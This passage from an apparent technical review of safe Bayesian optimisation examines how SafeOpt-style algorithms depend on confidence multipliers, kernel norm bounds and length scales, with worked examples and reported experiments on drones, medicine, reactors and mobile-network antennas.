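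A strict rate requires a long run. Tests at the seed lower the score only if $\alpha_{\text{algo}}$ is positive, which requires the tolerated number of failures, $T\alpha$, to be greater than $1 + (1-\Delta_1)/\eta$. The tolerated number must therefore always be more than one, so no rate below 3.3% will work in a run of 30 flights. With the settings of the example it must exceed 2.5, so a rate of 1% would need more than 250 tests.

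Zhang and colleagues first tested SAFE-BOCP on synthetic functions of one variable. In one experiment, they gave both SAFE-BOCP and SafeOpt a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. With a tolerated failure rate of 30% and 50 tests, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the rate throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value. SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all failures, exceeded the 30% rate for a considerable part of the run and reached 94.5%. With the correct kernel and a sufficient norm bound, SafeOpt had no failures, and accepting failures improved the result very little. In a run of 20 tests, SAFE-BOCP with a tolerated rate of 10% reached 84.5% of the best possible value, and SafeOpt reached 83%.

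In practice, users can rarely check the assumptions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the film experiment with ten users and 100 recommendations for each, and counted any film rated below 4 as unsafe. They could not calculate the norm of the rating function, so they gave SafeOpt a guessed bound of 3. SafeOpt recommended films below the threshold, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of such films within each rate they set. In a simulated chemical reactor, where they tuned temperature and acidity, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt met its target only when the measurements were noisy enough, because more noise widens its confidence intervals and makes it more cautious.

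A tolerated failure rate makes sense if failures are recoverable and about equally bad, as with a disliked film or a spoiled batch of chemicals. It makes no sense for a drone that breaks in its first crash, because the guarantee allows failures at any point in the run, including the first tests. The algorithm also counts slight and disastrous violations equally. Zhang and colleagues prove nothing similar to SafeOpt's second guarantee, so the search is not guaranteed to come close to the best reachable input.

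### When the limit is an outcome nobody observes

In medicine, safety often means that a new treatment must not be much worse for a patient than the established one would have been. This limit differs between patients, and nobody can observe it, because a patient who receives the new treatment does not receive the established one at the same time. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends SAFE-BOCP to this case.

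They replace the missing outcome with a cautious estimate. From earlier data on the established treatment they train a predictor on one part and use the other part, the calibration set, to measure how far the actual outcomes exceed the predictions. A high quantile of these errors, added to the prediction for a new patient, gives an upper bound $U$ on what the old treatment would have achieved. The bound is too low with a probability of at most $\nu$, which the user chooses. If $Y$ is the measured outcome of the new treatment and $\omega$ is the permitted shortfall, the treatment counts as safe if

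$$Y - U + \omega \ge 0.$$

For example, suppose the old drug is predicted to lower a patient's blood pressure by 8 units, the 99% quantile of the prediction errors is 5 and the permitted shortfall is 2. The upper bound is 13, so the new drug has to lower blood pressure by at least 11 units, and a drug only as good as the old one would count as a violation. Better predictions lower this threshold by reducing the errors. For $\nu = 0.01$, the calibration set must contain at least 99 patients, because with fewer the quantile is infinite.

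Sometimes $U$ will be too low and a real violation will go unnoticed. To compensate, Avery and colleagues run SAFE-BOCP with a stricter rate,

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \nu}{1 - \nu}.$$

With a tolerated rate of 5% and $\nu = 0.01$, the stricter rate is 4.04%. It falls quickly when the new treatment is compared with several old ones. With four estimated outcomes at 1% each, it is only about 1%.

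They tested the method on the reactor simulator and on film ratings, with 100 tests per run and a tolerated violation rate of 10%. The violations it counted stayed below that rate, and only a few of them were real. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded the tolerated rate. A version of the method with access to the true unobserved outcomes came closer to the tolerated rate because it did not need the cautious bound. The method often fell back on the established policy when the permitted shortfall was small. Increasing the shortfall made this less frequent and led to better results.

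The estimate is valid only if the calibration data resemble the new patients, or if the difference can be corrected by giving more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new ones. When Avery and colleagues changed the simulated population early in a run without updating the weights, the guarantee failed. For a population that changes gradually, they recommend giving the established treatment at every other step to keep the calibration data current, which uses half of the tests.

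Avery and colleagues state in their theorem that each test is safe with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, but the theorem rests on a result for SAFE-BOCP that limits the share of violations over the whole run. That result does not guarantee any individual patient a 95% chance of a safe treatment. Avery and colleagues write that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

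## Setting the width of the confidence bounds

If the user has chosen the right kernel, the width of the confidence bounds depends on the confidence multiplier $\beta$. Unsafe inputs enter the safe set if $\beta$ is too small, and the search never leaves the seed if $\beta$ is too large.

SafeOpt's proof needs a multiplier for which

$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) \quad \text{at every input } x \text{ and after every test } t$$

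holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### A multiplier that can be computed

In their 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues recommend

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{\det(I + K_t/\lambda)}{\delta}\right)}.$$

$B$ is the norm bound and $\delta$ the permitted failure probability. $R$ describes the strength of the noise. For normally distributed noise it is the standard deviation, and for bounded noise it can be set to the bound. $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the user enters into the GP formulas, which need not equal the true one. $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tested inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix of the same size, and $\det$ is the determinant.

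The first term covers the error that would remain if the readings were exact. With a prior mean of zero, the GP's estimate shrinks towards zero wherever there is little data, and for a function with norm at most $B$ the resulting error is at most $B\,\sigma_t(x)$. With a prior variance of 1, the interval far from all the tests therefore runs at least from $-B$ to $B$. It has to be that wide because the function could be a single kernel bump of height $B$ centred there, which has a norm of exactly $B$.

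The second term accounts for the noise and grows with the determinant, which depends on where the tests took place. Repeating a test at the same input raises the determinant slowly, while a test far from all the others multiplies it by $1 + 1/\lambda$.

This bound comes from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which researchers in the field largely overlooked for a decade. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) gives a simpler proof. Its version of the bound uses the square root of the determinant, while the formula above uses the determinant itself. Omitting the root makes the intervals slightly wider than necessary, which does not compromise safety.

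Earlier multipliers use the maximum information gain instead, which is the largest value that half the logarithm of the determinant could take for any placement of $t$ tests:

$$\gamma_t = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_t}\ \tfrac12 \ln\det(I + K_t/\lambda).$$

The multiplier from *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017), which most analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms now use, is

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}.$$

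The maximum makes this bound wider than necessary. With a prior variance of 1 and $\lambda = 0.01$, half the logarithm of the determinant is about 3.5 for ten tests at a single input and 23 for ten tests so far apart that they are unrelated. If the search range is large enough to hold ten unrelated inputs, the older formula uses 23 even when all ten tests took place at the seed.

The term $\gamma_t$ is also hard to evaluate. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) point out in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that the known limits on $\gamma_t$ for standard kernels describe how fast it grows in the long run, whereas a controller needs an actual number after a few tests. They remedy this by calculating the multiplier from the inputs already tested. SafeOpt can do this because it already recomputes its intervals after every test.

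Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with the computable multiplier Real-β-SafeOpt. Both the algorithm and the bound already existed, so they claim no new mathematics, but they knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that used a theoretically valid multiplier. The 2015 paper does not report its exact settings, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from its descriptions that it also used a rule of thumb. The multiplier requires a determinant, which is slow to compute for large matrices, but a tuning run rarely has more than a few dozen tests.

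### The margin after one test

A small calculation shows why a valid multiplier is unpopular. The figures are arithmetic from the formula, not results from an experiment. Let $B = 10$, $R = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, with a prior variance of 1. After one test, $K_t$ is the single number 1 and the determinant is $1 + 1/0.01 = 101$, so

$$\beta = 10 + \sqrt{2\ln(101/0.01)} \approx 10 + 4.3 = 14.3.$$

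The standard deviation at the tested input is $\sqrt{1 - 1/1.01} \approx 0.0995$, so the lower bound there is about 1.42 below the mean. With a multiplier of 2, it would be only 0.20 below. Taking the square root of the determinant slightly reduces the multiplier, to 13.7, and the margin, to 1.37.

The formula in the original SafeOpt theorem, with its factor of 300 and its cubed logarithm, is far worse. It gives a multiplier above 300 and a margin above 30, although a function with a norm of 10 always stays between −10 and 10. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021) still uses this formula in its guarantee for safe controllers.

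The next table adds other norm bounds. Its last column shows how many times SafeOpt must test the seed before the seed's lower bound rises above the threshold, assuming the seed's readings average 1 above the threshold.

| Setting | Multiplier after one test | Margin at the tested input | Tests of the seed before the safe set can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| $B = 2.5$ | 6.8 | 0.68 | 1 |
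| $B = 10$ | 14.3 | 1.42 | 3 |
| $B = 20$ | 24.3 | 2.42 | 7 |
| $B = 100$ | 104.3 | 10.4 | 111 |

The margin is 1.42, even though the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, mainly because the norm bound contributes about 1.0 ($10 \times 0.0995$). The multiplier has to be large enough for every input, which makes it much larger than necessary at an input that the algorithm has just tested. For that input alone, a margin of about 0.35 would be enough for 99% confidence with normally distributed noise. SafeOpt cannot use this smaller margin because it applies one multiplier to the whole search range. Testing the same input again narrows the interval, but it takes 58 tests to reduce the margin to 0.20, which a multiplier of 2 gives after one test.

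By contrast, lowering the permitted failure probability $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% raises the multiplier only from 14.3 to 15.3. A user who wants a shorter search therefore gains almost nothing by raising $\delta$, and would have to justify a smaller $B$ instead.

Fiedler and colleagues describe the computable intervals as rarely much wider than those from the usual rules of thumb. This can only be true for functions with a small norm, because at a norm of 10 the intervals are seven times as wide as with a multiplier of 2. The difference is noticeable when only 30 flights are available.

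### Why practitioners choose 2, 3 or 4

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 for the drone, and later work on robots used 3 or 4. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests that implementers used constants instead because the first valid bound contains very large numbers and the second is hard to evaluate.

If the function were a random draw from the GP, its value at any one input would lie within two standard deviations of the mean about 95% of the time. Only the lower bound matters for safety, and it would be wrong about 2.3% of the time. But SafeOpt relies on its bounds at many inputs. With 20 inputs whose values are independent, the chance that all 20 lower bounds are correct is 63% for a multiplier of 2, 97% for 3 and more than 99.9% for 4. Under this assumption, 4 would be a cautious choice.

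However, the calculation assumes that the function is a random draw from the GP. SafeOpt's guarantee is for one fixed function, which may be unusual. For example, a function with a norm of 10 may have a value of −10 at an input far from all tests. The GP's mean there is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so a multiplier of 4 puts the lower bound at only −4. A value of −10 is practically impossible under the random-draw assumption, but a guarantee for every function with a norm of at most 10 must allow for it.

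With $\lambda$ equal to the true noise variance and $\delta = 0.01$, the noise term alone is 3.7 after the first test, even in the version with the square root. Multipliers of 2 and 3 are therefore too small for the theorem, however small the real function's norm is, and a multiplier of 4 allows a norm of only about 0.3. The noise term also grows as the tests spread out, while a constant multiplier does not.

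The theorem therefore gives no safety guarantee for a run with a constant multiplier, even if that run happens to be safe. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe add that the ingredients of a valid bound at least have a clear meaning, whereas nobody has a principled way to derive a constant such as 2 from the properties of a real system.

### How often the bounds fail

The bounds may still hold even if the proof is invalid, so Fiedler and colleagues tested them in simulation. They used a squared exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, to generate 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets, each with readings at 100 random inputs and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. They gave the GP the correct kernel and noise level, and checked on a fine grid whether the function stayed inside the intervals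 for a multiplier of 2.

With a multiplier of 2, the function left the confidence bounds in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average, so the failures must have been very uneven. The bounds nearly always held for some functions and failed most of the time for others. A user who doesn't know the function can't tell which kind it is.

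This figure is harder to interpret because the preprint and the published version report the same result for different ranges. In the published version, the functions are defined from 0 to 1, where the readings also lie. The preprint describes the check as covering −2 to 2, with readings only between 0 and 1. On the wider range, many of the failures could lie far from any data.

A function that leaves its interval does not always cause an unsafe test, since it may do so at an input the search never visits, or by rising above the interval. They therefore ran SafeOpt itself in a second experiment. For each function, they set the threshold at the mean minus 0.2 standard deviations, so that each problem had both safe and unsafe inputs. They gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope, so that only the multiplier could be wrong. They ran every setting 10,000 times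 on each of the 100 functions, for a total of a million runs per setting. The norm bounds were 2.5 (an underestimate), 10 (the correct value) and 20 (an overestimate), with $\delta = 0.01$ in each case.

| | Constant 2 | $B = 2.5$ | $B = 10$ (correct) | $B = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe test, all functions | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with an unsafe test, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
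| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the function's value at the input the model predicts to be best, measured from the threshold as a share of the distance to the function's maximum.

With a multiplier of 2, about one run in 25 included an unsafe test. On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs did. Fiedler and colleagues selected this function because it showed so many violations, so a typical user should not expect the same rate. They defend the choice by arguing that a hard safety guarantee has to hold for every function that meets the assumptions. This is correct, and with 10,000 runs, the high rate is very unlikely to be an accident of selection.

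The permitted failure rate of 1% applies to each function separately, so an average below 1% does not show that the underestimate was harmless. In the column for $B = 2.5$, the average is 0.859%, but the rate on the worst function was more than 13 times as high. The multiplier in these runs was also well above any constant in common use. It was already above 6 after the first test, as in the worked example, which has the same noise, prior variance and $\delta$. Replacing 2 with 3 or 4 would therefore probably not have been enough on the worst function.

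With the correct norm, none of the million runs included an unsafe test. The guarantee would have allowed about 10,000 runs with one, so the valid multiplier is much more cautious than the user asked for. This caution also kept nearly a third of the runs from starting and lowered final performance by about six percentage points compared with a multiplier of 2.

These conditions are favourable because the functions came from the kernel that the GP used, the slope limit was correct and there was only one input to tune. On a real system the kernel may also be wrong, most often in its length scale, and this causes additional violations.

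### Why engineering knowledge does not yield a norm bound

Real-β-SafeOpt worked because Fiedler and colleagues had built the functions themselves and so knew their norms. A user has to get $B$ another way, and several known expressions for the norm might seem to help.

One of them uses the function's values at a finite number of inputs. If $v$ is the list of exact values and $K$ the table of kernel values between those inputs, then

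$$\|f\|_k \ge \sqrt{v^T K^{-1} v}.$$

The right-hand side is the smallest norm of any function that passes through all the values. If the function is 1 at some input, its norm is at least 1. If it is also 0 at a second input half a length scale away, this lower bound rises to 1.6 for the Matérn kernel of the earlier examples. A third value may raise it again. Data can therefore show that the norm is larger than assumed, but cannot establish the upper bound $B$ that SafeOpt needs. The formula also requires exact values, and the user has only noisy ones.

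Another way is to split the function into waves. For kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, the squared norm is, up to a constant factor,

$$\|f\|_k^2 \propto \int \frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{\hat k(\omega)}\,d\omega,$$

where $\hat f(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$ in the function and $\hat k(\omega)$ is its strength in the kernel. Smooth kernels contain almost no fast waves, so the division gives fast waves an enormous weight. This fits the idea that the norm measures roughness, but it makes the number hopeless to estimate. With a squared exponential kernel, a ripple whose wavelength is one length scale has about 370 million times the weight of a very slow wave. Even if the ripple is only one ten-thousandth as strong as the slow wave, it contributes about twice as much to the norm. An engineer would have to rule out ripples that no sensor on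 the machine could detect.

A third representation, based on Mercer's theorem, treats the function as a sum of basic shapes determined by the kernel, each multiplied by a coefficient. The norm is then computed from a weighted sum of the squared coefficients. Statisticians use this representation to study how fast kernel methods learn, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no practically relevant case where it has produced a norm bound.

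*Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the norm: the largest value of the function divided by the smallest value of the kernel on the search range. Engineers often know the largest value a quantity can take, so a valid limit of this kind would solve the problem. However, this one doesn't hold in general, because the norm also depends on how fast the function varies, which its largest value doesn't limit. For example, the earlier pair of opposite bumps has a sum with a norm of 0.66. If the search range is the stretch between their centres, the function never exceeds 0.22 there and the Matérn kernel never falls below 0.78, so the proposed limit is about 0.27, less than half the norm.

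The problem attracted little attention for a long time because most kernel methods never use a numerical bound on the norm. A proof about how fast such a method learns may assume that the norm is finite, but the user doesn't have to enter a value. SafeOpt, however, uses this value directly in the lower bounds that determine which inputs to test. In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe hoped that domain knowledge could supply the norm bound, but left the method for deriving it to future work. By 2025, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe had concluded that typical engineering knowledge cannot currently provide it.

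Better statistics have not removed the need for a norm bound. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends the noise term to noise with more frequent large errors than the usual theorems allow, but the multiplier still includes a separate term for the norm bound. That term is unavoidable for intervals of this type, because even noiseless measurements don't show what a function does between the tested inputs.

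### Why a very large bound is no escape

If nobody knows the norm, entering a number that is certainly large enough keeps the intervals valid, but it also makes them too wide and can prevent the search from starting. In the experiments, entering 20 instead of the correct norm of 10 raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%. In the worked example, a bound of 100 means testing the seed 111 times before any other input can enter the safe set. A budget of 20 or 30 tests would run out first, and the user would have learned only how the machine performs with its existing settings.

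The user also can't be certain that a chosen value of $B$ is large enough. Someone who enters 50 can't tell whether that is five times the true value or half of it. An overestimate is noticeable because the search stalls, but with an underestimate the search explores and finds good results until it tests something unsafe. Lowering $B$ until the search starts to move is therefore unreliable, because movement doesn't show that $B$ is still a valid bound.

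For these reasons, Fiedler and colleagues argue that a hard safety guarantee should not depend on the norm. Their alternative, LoSBO, uses limits on the function's slope and on the noise to certify inputs as safe. Other researchers instead try to estimate the norm during the run.

### The case for constant multipliers

Many people have tuned real robots with constant multipliers and reported good results. Fiedler and colleagues accept this evidence and conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms, as used in practice, produce cautious behaviour but do not ensure hard safety. Their own figures support both conclusions. In problems where a large part of the range was unsafe, 96% of the runs with a multiplier of 2 had no unsafe test and only 2% failed to start.

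If failures are recoverable, a 4% chance of one somewhere in the run may be acceptable in return for a search that gets started. That risk is too high when failures are not recoverable, and the worst function shows that the true risk could be seven times as large.

Successful runs are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. None of the 30 flights in the first drone experiment fell below the threshold, but they all belong to a single tuning run. Even on the worst function, more than 70% of runs with a multiplier of 2 had no unsafe tests, so one safe run does little to show that a multiplier is large enough. Showing that the risk per run is about 1% would take a long series of independent runs on similar systems, and few laboratories do more than a handful.

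Fiedler and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare the performance of Real-β-SafeOpt with that of constant multipliers, because the two solve different problems. Finding a constant by trial and error involves unsafe tests before the official run begins, and taking one from other people's experiments gives up the hard safety requirement. The comparison is still informative for someone who has decided on cautious search anyway. The runs with $B = 2.5$ reached the same final performance as those with a multiplier of 2, with about a fifth as many violations. At least on these functions, the customary 2 added risk without improving the result, and a multiplier of 6 or 7 would have been a better rule of thumb.

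## Choosing the kernel and its length scale

The multiplier sets the width of the confidence bounds by scaling a standard deviation that comes from the kernel. If the kernel makes this standard deviation ten times too small at some input, even a multiplier of 7 gives bounds that are much too narrow there. Of the kernel's parameters, the length scale usually matters most.

### A wrong length scale between two tests

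Suppose the inputs 0.4 and 0.6 have both given a reading of 1, with negligible noise. The threshold is 0, the multiplier is 2, and the GP has a Matérn kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1. The variant without a Lipschitz constant must now decide whether the input 0.5 is safe. For an input halfway between two readings of 1, the GP formulas reduce to

$$\mu = \frac{2a}{1+b}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{2a^2}{1+b},$$

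where $a$ is the kernel value between the midpoint and either test, and $b$ is the kernel value between the two tests. The next table gives the results for three length scales. Its last column shows how far from a single reading of 1 the variant certifies inputs.

| Length scale | Mean at 0.5 | Standard deviation at 0.5 | Lower bound at 0.5 | Distance certified by one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
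| 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.77 | −0.69 | 0.032 |
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

If the true length scale is 0.1 and the variant uses it, the value at 0.5 has a 13% chance of being negative, and the variant rightly leaves that input out of the safe set. If the variant uses a length scale of 0.4 instead, it certifies the input as safe, and only a multiplier above 5.8 would exclude it. A true value of −0.3 there would be 1.5 standard deviations below the mean in the correct model and 7.5 in the wrong one.

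With a length scale of 0.02, a test certifies inputs only up to 0.006 away. On a grid with steps of 0.01, even the nearest neighbour is too far, so the safe set never grows. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the uncertainty at the neighbour comes from the kernel, not the noise. As with the norm bound, the user notices the error only when it is overcautious, because the search then stalls.

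The prior standard deviation $\kappa$ can cause the same problem. When noise is negligible, halving $\kappa$ leaves the mean unchanged and halves the width of every interval.

When the length scale is too long, the original algorithm's slope rule gives only partial protection, even with a correct $L$, because the lower bounds at untested inputs in the safe set are too high.

A wrong length scale also invalidates the norm bound $B$, because the norm depends on the kernel. A function that takes the values 1, −0.3 and 1 at the three inputs has a norm of at least 2.0 with a length scale of 0.1, and at least 7.6 with 0.4. For functions of one variable and this Matérn kernel, a length scale four times too long can raise the norm up to eightfold. With the squared exponential kernel, if the length scale is more than about 1.41 times too long, a single kernel bump of the true width has an infinite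 norm, so no value of $B$ is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues point out that choosing the right family of kernels may therefore not be enough for the theorem to apply.

### Why fitting the length scale during the run is dangerous

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation the user seldom has to know the length scale. After each test, the software refits it, typically by choosing the value that makes the readings so far most probable, so a poor first guess wastes a few tests.

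In the example above, this procedure picks the dangerous length scale. The two readings of 1 are 2.2 times as probable with a length scale of 0.4 as with 0.1, and their probability keeps rising as the length scale grows, so the fit chooses the longest value the software allows. The algorithm then certifies 0.5 as safe and may test it. If the reading is −0.3, a length scale of 0.1 becomes more than ten billion times as probable as 0.4, and the next fit corrects the mistake. Such a test does little harm in ordinary optimisation, but in a safe search it has already violated the safety constraint by the time the length scale is corrected.

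More data from the safe region may not help to estimate the length scale. A controller's performance may change slowly over a wide range of gains and then become unstable with a small further change. The early readings all come from the range where performance changes slowly, so they suggest a long length scale. The readings that would reveal the steep part lie near or beyond the safety limit.

A later correction to the length scale may also come too late in the 2015 algorithm, because its lower bounds can only rise. A bound computed with too long a length scale stays in force after the fit has shortened the length scale.

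Fiedler and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for fitted kernels are only slowly emerging, and they keep the kernel fixed in their analysis. They add that work on ordinary Bayesian optimisation with a wrong kernel does not fill this gap, because its methods may sample unsafe inputs. Marco and colleagues fit the kernel during the run, but their method accepts failures and learns from them.

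### What the experiments found

Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt, the version with the computable multiplier, length scales that were too long or too short. As in their experiment with different norm bounds, they ran it 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. This time the functions came from a Matérn kernel, and the algorithm received the correct norm bound. Each run had 20 tests.

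With a length scale four times too long, the algorithm tested unsafe inputs. It is unclear how often, because the published paper, like the preprint, gives contradictory figures. It reports violations in 12.57% of runs over all functions, but in 9.43% (943 of 10,000) for the worst function, and an average cannot be higher than the worst case. Whichever figure is wrong, violations occurred in more than 9% of the runs on at least one function, although the user had permitted 1%. The norm bound of 10 was correct only for the true kernel. With the longer length scale, the norm may have been as high as 80, so the multiplier that was valid for the true kernel was no longer valid.

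Performance suffered more with a length scale of 0.2 times the true value than with the overestimate. This was also true of LoSBO, which certifies inputs without the GP but still uses it to choose the next test.

They also generated functions from a Matérn kernel and gave the algorithm a squared exponential kernel with the same length scale. Performance was practically the same as with the correct kernel, which they suspect was because the length scale was correct. The result is less reassuring about safety than about the search, since functions as rough as a Matérn bump have an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel.

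*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a 2026 paper on mobile-network antennas, compares two length scales on simulated networks. Its experiments mainly use a value of 1, which the paper calls a standard choice in the literature. That is a weak reason, because a length scale is in the units of the input, and a value from another problem means little unless the inputs are scaled the same way. The appendix repeats the experiments with a length scale of 4. This suited the antenna's tilt, which affects performance smoothly, but slightly worsened the results for its beamwidth, whose effect varies a lot. The paper warns that the longer length scale raises the risk of choosing unsafe settings, but it does not report how many violations occurred with either value.

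One length scale for all inputs can thus be too short for one and too long for another. A user who knows that the inputs differ can give each its own length scale, and should favour short values where there is little evidence. The last column of the table can be used to check quickly whether a length scale is too short to be practical, because the grid must be finer than the distance that one test certifies.

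### Covering a range of length scales

The user could supply an interval of length scales instead of a single value. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) constructs an error bound wide enough to contain the bounds for every length scale in such an interval. If the interval in the example runs from 0.1 to 0.4, the lower bound at the input 0.5 is at most −0.69, its value for a length scale of 0.1, so the input stays out of the safe set.

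The method starts from a prior distribution over length scales and uses data to narrow the interval. This is safer than picking the single most probable value, because two readings that favour 0.4 over 0.1 by a factor of 2.2 are far too little evidence to rule out 0.1. However, the user must assume that the function is a random draw from a GP. SafeOpt's theorem covers a fixed function, and according to the paper, there is no evident way to narrow the interval in that setting. A prior that excludes the true length scale would also bring back the original problem.

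### Learning the kernel from earlier tasks

*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) presents SaMBO, a method that uses data from similar earlier tasks to choose the GP's prior before a new run begins. For example, a factory could use data from ten machines it has already tuned to choose the prior for a similar new one. SaMBO works with existing safe algorithms, including SafeOpt.

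It builds on F-PACOH, a technique from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*. Neural networks represent the GP's mean and kernel and are trained to make the earlier measurements probable. This alone could make the model overconfident where no earlier machine provided data. F-PACOH therefore draws random sets of inputs from the whole search range and penalises the learned prior for deviating at those inputs from a zero-mean GP with a squared exponential kernel. Where earlier data are lacking, the learned prior stays close to this plain GP, so the uncertainty stays high.

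The plain GP still needs a length scale and a variance, and choosing them by hand would bring back the old problem. Rothfuss and colleagues choose them by checking predictions against the earlier data. They measure calibration (how closely the intervals' stated confidence matches the share of measurements they contain) and sharpness (how narrow the intervals are). If 95% intervals contain only 70 of 100 measurements, the length scale may be too long or the variance too small. They then search for settings that give narrow intervals without losing calibration.

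The method assumes that the earlier functions are representative of the new one, for instance that all of them are independent draws from the same random process. The data within each earlier task may come from a safe search, which helps because often no other data exist. Data from safe searches tend to lack measurements from unsafe regions, so the return to the plain GP matters most where SafeOpt has to decide whether to expand the safe set.

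On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors substantially reduced the number of tests that safe optimisers needed, and Rothfuss and colleagues report no loss of safety. This supports the method for machines that resemble each other. However, good calibration is an average over earlier tasks, and SafeOpt's safety depends on every lower bound being correct on the new task. If the eleventh machine has a worn bearing and reacts more sharply than the other ten, the learned length scale will be too long, and the earlier data will not reveal this.

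### Using measurements from a simulator or another machine

Learned priors transfer assumptions about how functions behave, but all the measurements still come from tests on the new machine. Multi-task optimisation also transfers measurements. It models several related functions together, such as a simulator and the real machine, and multiplies the ordinary kernel by the correlation between the tasks.

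The user must then also specify the correlation, and too high a value can lead the algorithm to certify unsafe inputs. Suppose the simulator gives a noiseless reading of 1 at a setting that has never been tried on the machine, with the same threshold, multiplier and prior as before. If the correlation is 0.95, the model predicts 0.95 for the machine, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The lower bound is 0.33, so the algorithm certifies the setting from the simulator reading alone. At a correlation of 0.8, the lower bound is −0.4, and the setting is not certified. If the user enters a correlation of 0.95 but the true value is 0.5, the setting has a 28% chance of being unsafe.

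*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2023) treats the correlation between tasks as unknown. It takes the idea of a bound that holds for a range of kernel settings and applies it to correlation matrices. The user specifies a prior distribution over these matrices, and the method increases the confidence multiplier so that the bounds remain valid despite the uncertainty. The paper assumes that the functions are random draws from a GP in which all tasks share a known kernel and only the correlations are unknown. The method therefore protects against trusting the simulator too much, but not against a wrong length scale.

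CoSBO, the algorithm from *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, borrows data from one other antenna, the collaborator. Before tuning the tilt of a new antenna, it compares how the new antenna and the candidates perform at different beamwidths, and chooses the candidate with the highest correlation. It then adds ten tilt values predicted by the collaborator's model to the new antenna's GP and runs SafeOpt-MC. Each borrowed value has the correlation as an extra input, while the antenna's own readings have a 1. The GP therefore treats borrowed values as less certain, and how much less depends on how the kernel handles this extra input.

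The simulations covered 15 network scenarios, with ten starting points each. With the best collaborators, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven tests earlier than SafeOpt-MC. This could save a week in a live network where each test takes a day. For beamwidth, CoSBO had a small early advantage, but the two algorithms' results largely overlapped. The experimenters then chose the least correlated collaborators, with average correlations of 0.15 for tilt and 0.39 for beamwidth. The advantage disappeared, but CoSBO did no worse than SafeOpt-MC.

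So misleading data did not slow the search, but they may have made it less safe. The paper gives no violation counts for good or bad collaborators. In one example run, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions, and the algorithm explored all of them, including settings that no measurement on the new antenna had certified as safe. The correlation also compares the shape of two curves but ignores their level. Coverage scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 correlate perfectly with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but with a safety threshold of 0.5, only the first three are safe. CoSBO computes the correlation from performance but transfers safety values as well.

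In the simulations, the experimenters also rescaled every function using its true minimum and maximum, which nobody would know in a live network. They propose a minimum correlation below which the algorithm would reject a collaborator, but leave it to future work. Until someone has tested such a safeguard, a cautious user could use borrowed data to choose where to search, but rely only on the machine's own readings to certify inputs as safe.

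### When the system changes during the run

So far we have assumed that the function stays the same while the algorithm learns it, but real systems wear out, warm up and face changing demand. SafeOpt treats a reading from the first day as if it were new, and the 2015 version never removes an input from the safe set. An input can therefore become unsafe after the algorithm has correctly certified it as safe.

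*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two inputs and a circular safe region that moves back and forth every 50 steps. The seed's safety value starts at 0.91, above the threshold of 0. By step 18 it has fallen below 0, and it stays there until step 32, but SafeOpt classifies the seed as safe throughout.

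Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, adds time to the kernel:

$$k\big((x,t),(x',t')\big) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma_1^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right).$$

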